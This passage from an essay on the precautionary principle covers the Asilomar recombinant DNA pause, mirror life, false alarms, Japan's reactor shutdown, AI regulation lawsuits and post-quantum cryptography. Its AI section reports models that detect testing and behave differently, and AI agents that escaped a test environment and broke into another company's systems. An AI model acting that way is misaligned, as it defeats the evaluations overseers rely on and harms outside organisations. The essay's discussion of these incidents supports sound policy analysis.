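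For a new product, engineers may at least be able to limit the worst case. Suppose a company could withdraw the new technology quickly and repair enough of the damage to reduce *δ*₂ from 100 to 40. The greatest regret from choosing it would fall to 0.2 × 40 = 8, below the 10 for the old technology, so the comparison would favor the new technology. No company could have promised this for CFCs, because they hardly react with anything and any harm they did was therefore likely to last a long time.

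## What precaution toward new technology has done in practice

Biologists once stopped a promising line of research before it had hurt anyone, because they could not predict what it might do. We now know the outcome, so the case is a good test of precaution against unknown risks.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. A colleague asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and carried cancer genes from person to person. Berg did not know, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. The method, known as recombinant DNA, was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

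In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required sealed rooms and strains of *E. coli* too weak to live outside a laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs, remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued stricter rules in 1976.

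The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. Researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice almost never became infected. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain long stretches that bacteria cannot cut out, so bacteria that picked up such a gene would usually fail to make its protein. Nobody at Asilomar had foreseen this. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, no such experiment had endangered public health.

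The rules slowed some researchers down. They required such strict containment for the human insulin gene that Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard took its experiment to a British military laboratory in 1978, where it cloned rat insulin by mistake. A rival team working with the company Genentech built the human gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover, and made human insulin first. American regulators approved it in 1982, so the rules probably did not delay treatment for diabetics by much.

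Rees said in his 2014 lecture that the Asilomar move was in retrospect "perhaps over-cautious", though it had seemed an encouraging precedent. But a precaution can turn out to be unnecessary without having been a mistake. In 1974 nobody could rule out a contagious cancer, and the pause lasted only about seven months. The later rules also let researchers keep learning by allowing experiments to continue behind barriers. The strictest rules of 1976 are harder to defend because they remained in force while the evidence against them grew.

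Rees doubts that scientists could repeat Asilomar, because biologists are now far more numerous, more widely spread and under more commercial pressure. Even in the 1970s the agreement did not bind everyone. The Soviet Union was then building up a secret biological weapons programme, and scientists in that programme went on to use genetic engineering on dangerous germs.

A later pause had a less clear result. In 2012, researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands showed that it was surprisingly easy to make a dangerous influenza virus spread between mammals. The US government stopped funding such work in October 2014, partly for fear of accidents, and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits that ran to about a thousand pages. It lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing experiments case by case. When it ordered another pause in 2025, virologists still disagreed about whether the research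 was worth its risks, so a pause does not always produce the evidence needed to settle an argument.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, but living things almost always use just one form of each. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has built one, but chemists have been making individual mirror molecules for decades. Some are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down.

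In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, without convincing evidence that they would be safe. Two of the scientists wrote in *Think Global Health* that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology, which they expected to become possible in 10 to 30 years. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise their targets largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while having few natural enemies.

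Several links in this argument are uncertain. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, though The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* points out that its makers could engineer it to digest more of them. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), British scientific advisers have also suggested that the reversed shapes that would hide the bacterium from the immune system might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

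The scientists had a good explanation to reason from, so they could describe the danger of mirror life before anyone had made it, much as Jules Verne could predict land at the South Pole. Mirror life is an example of precaution against a danger that people have foreseen but never observed. We can't learn from it how to deal with a danger that nobody has imagined.

By late 2026 the restraint was still largely voluntary. The Biologist reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), the World Health Organization advised in February that researchers continue to explore useful mirror molecules but not make mirror organisms that reproduce. ECOticias also reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on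 mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund work aimed at making mirror organisms.

Others want governments to go further. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments and discussing regulation of the key technologies later. According to kz24.news, RAND published a strategy in July 2026 to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, and *The Economist* has called for checks on orders of unusual biochemicals and limits on AI systems that could help create it.

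The main dispute is over how much a ban should cover. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would be a cheap way to make mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. If the ban covers only complete organisms, researchers may go on making the parts until assembling them is easy. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, concluded that researchers had already built several of these parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. It warned that further progress could enable a wider range of people to try to build a mirror cell.

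So far this precaution seems worthwhile. Chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria, so researchers give up little more than a cheaper way of producing them, and they may avoid releasing a germ that nobody could take back. Researchers can also safely test part of the argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. But they cannot fully test it without making the organism, so people may never find out if the fear is groundless.

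### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate many dangers that turn out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and looked for those in which a government had regulated as a precaution and scientists had later found no real danger.

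Hansen and Tickner found that only four of the 88 cases involved unnecessary precaution. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. American regulators also restricted the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism does not apply to people. The other two cases were restrictions on irradiated food and the response to a fungus that attacked American maize. Hansen and Tickner classified the remaining 84 as real risks, open scientific questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or attempts to reduce one risk that increased another.

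These criteria make false alarms hard to find. If scientists still disagree about a chemical after thirty years, the case does not count, even though people have paid for the restrictions all along. Scientists can rarely show that something is completely harmless, so a costly rule against a negligible danger may never count as a false alarm. Excluding measures that replaced one risk with another also leaves out some of the worst results of precaution. Tickner was already a well-known supporter of the precautionary principle, which is a reason to look closely at how he and Hansen sorted the cases, though it does not make their analysis wrong.

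Even if they sorted every case correctly, we can't use four out of 88 as the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary, because the list includes only measures that critics had complained about. To find that rate, we would need a list of all precautionary measures. The study does show that many of the critics' favourite examples were poor ones.

The number of false alarms also matters less than their cost. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and prevents £20 million of damage when the danger is real. If ten alarms out of eleven are false, people spend £11 million to avoid a loss of £20 million, which is still worthwhile. If each precaution costs £3 million, they spend £33 million and would do better to ignore the alarms. Some precautions also kill people. Several hundred of the people vaccinated against swine flu developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis,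 and some died.

### Japan's reactors and the price of electricity

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors. Power companies replaced them mainly with imported coal, oil and gas, which cost more, and in some regions the price of electricity rose by as much as 38 percent. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how these price increases affected people's health.

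Some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others, so their electricity prices rose more. The study used this difference to estimate how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose. It then compared deaths at different temperatures in 21 large cities, before and after the price rises. Cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more, presumably because some people heated their homes less.

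Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities had 28 percent of Japan's population. If people elsewhere reacted in the same way, the national figure would be about

1,280/0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths.

An earlier count attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, and the official count for the prefecture has since passed 2,300. Many of the dead were old or ill people who had left hospitals and nursing homes in a hurry. The evacuation was a precaution, so most of the deaths that people attribute to the accident came from efforts to protect the public from radiation.

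The 1,280 deaths are an estimate from a statistical model, and other changes after 2011, such as campaigns to save energy, could have affected some regions more than others. The study also measures the harm the shutdown caused but not the harm it prevented. The reactors might have had another accident, and inspectors needed time to check them against new safety standards. If a second accident would have killed 10,000 people, the chance of one in those four years without the shutdown would have had to be 46 percent for the shutdown to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Few experts would have put the chance anywhere near that high. Someone who also cares about lost farmland and abandoned towns would consider the shutdown justified at a lower chance.

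The government could have prevented deaths in cold homes after the shutdown by subsidising heating for poorer households or restarting the safest reactors sooner. But the officials who closed the reactors were thinking about radiation, and the deaths resulted from higher electricity bills. Precautions, like inventions, can have unforeseen effects, and a government that looks only for dangers in the technology is likely to miss them.

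### AI and the evidence dilemma

Governments regulating AI lack the kind of record that Japan had for nuclear power, and they have no agreed pause like the one before Asilomar. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls their problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but good evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first.

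This resembles Collingridge's dilemma about controlling any new technology, but with AI even the tests can be misleading. According to the report, some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in use. Because a mouse cannot recognize an experiment in this way, a good result from testing such a model is weaker evidence of safety than a good result from a mouse.

One response is to decide in advance what evidence should lead to what action. For example, a company could promise that if a model becomes able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous germ, the company will not release it without stronger safeguards. According to the report, twelve companies published or updated frameworks broadly of this kind in 2025. Scientists at Asilomar used a similar method when they tied the strictness of containment to the estimated danger. This avoids imposing the heaviest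 restrictions before there is any sign of trouble, but it only works for dangers that someone has thought to test for. Companies can also rewrite their promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

An appeal to precaution alone had little effect. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month halt to the most advanced AI work, but Druzin and colleagues note that no pause followed. By the autumn of 2026 there was more evidence of harm. In July, hundreds of AI agents had escaped their test environment at OpenAI and broken into another company's systems. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesman then said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*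 (2026). People acted once something had gone wrong, which is a reasonable way to learn as long as they can recover from the first serious failure.

### A lawsuit that relies on the developers' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than today's, and to stop AI from directing on its own any research into such systems. Claims Journal reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

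The groups argue largely from what the developers have said. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. It also cites Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, in which the company warned that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The groups add that independent experts support these warnings, that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and that the systems are already breaking into computers without human direction.

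The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, which may matter a great deal in court, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is. AI developers, unlike most people describing their own product, may gain from exaggerating its risks because this makes it sound powerful, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong. Amodei's 25 percent is his estimate of the chance of a loosely described outcome, which could include much less than extinction. The July escape and the break-ins are better evidence of a problem with control, but nobody can calculate from them how likely a far worse failure is.

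The groups' case rests on dangers that they say the developers foresaw: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control. This spares them from having to prove a danger that nobody can describe, but it means that a court would also have to weigh the known dangers of a freeze. The order would bind five American developers and none of their foreign rivals, so waiting might achieve little if those rivals soon caught up. However, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that some of the companies' chief executives have supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. A court order could help them if each would be willing to wait but fears being the only one.

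Companies also take a legal risk when they agree among themselves to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly making such an agreement. The biologists who agreed on a pause in 1974 didn't have to worry about competition law, because they were mostly university researchers with nothing to sell.

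### Preparing instead of restricting

People can also protect themselves against a technology's harms without restricting the technology. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they called for collective action to strengthen defences, especially for critical services such as hospitals and water plants. This advice may be good, but it also suits AI developers, because restrictions would cost them money, while hospitals would have to do much of the preparing.

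In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had come across flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Because the flaws are mathematical, they had always been present in these systems, which billions of people use. The companies did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods.

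Replacements for the affected encryption already existed. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use, and in 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, began a public search for methods that would resist one. It published the first resulting standards in 2024. These use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new weaknesses do not affect them. Both companies had planned to switch to these standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Preparing for quantum computers left people better prepared for a different threat, which fits Deutsch's view that knowledge can protect against dangers nobody has yet identified.

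The timing was partly luck. If the same discoveries had come in 2015, no standard replacements would have been ready. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already switching to new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

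Replacements can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK, so the attack did no damage. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, another candidate replacement, with about an hour of computation on an ordinary processor. Cryptographers guard against such surprises by developing methods based on different mathematical problems and designing systems so that engineers can replace one method with another.

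Having a replacement is also less useful if people are slow to install it. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once he knows how to break the code. The mathematician Michele Mosca summed up the problem in an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to change the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old method. Some secrets will be exposed if

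*x* + *y* > *z*.

A hospital that must protect its records for ten years and needs five years to switch to new encryption is safe only if its current encryption stays unbroken for fifteen years. Even if it could switch in one year, the current encryption would have to last eleven. Switching faster can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, so preparation has to begin long before anyone knows it is necessary.

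Supporters of restriction can object that the AI models created the emergency, because the flaws did no harm while nobody could find them, like the burning sands on Nielsen's imaginary planet. The companies answer that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. An intelligence agency might also have found the flaws years ago and kept quiet, as GCHQ did with its encryption method. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the emergency is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA separately called the discoveries a significant threat on the same day.

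Besides preparing, the companies restricted access to their findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These restrictions give everyone else more time to change over and need to hold only until most people have.

Preparation is also easy to overrate before a disaster tests it. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for its readiness for an epidemic, but the country then had one of the highest death rates from COVID-19 among rich nations. Its excellent laboratories helped produce vaccines within a year, but it was short of masks and tests in the first months, and many people distrusted official advice.

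Whether restriction or preparation is the better use of money depends on how many dangers a defence can cover. Suppose there are ten possible dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of doing £100 billion of damage, and people can name only one of them. A ban that removes the named danger saves 0.01 × £100 billion = £1 billion on average. A general defence that cuts the damage from all ten by a fifth saves

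10 × 0.01 × £100 billion × 0.2 = £2 billion,

although nobody can say what nine of the dangers are. But suppose the named danger would do a hundred times as much damage as the others and the defence does not work against it. The ban then saves £100 billion on average, and the defence only £1.8 billion. Mirror bacteria may be a danger of this kind. Doctors might find antibiotics that protect people from them, but nobody could treat every forest and field.
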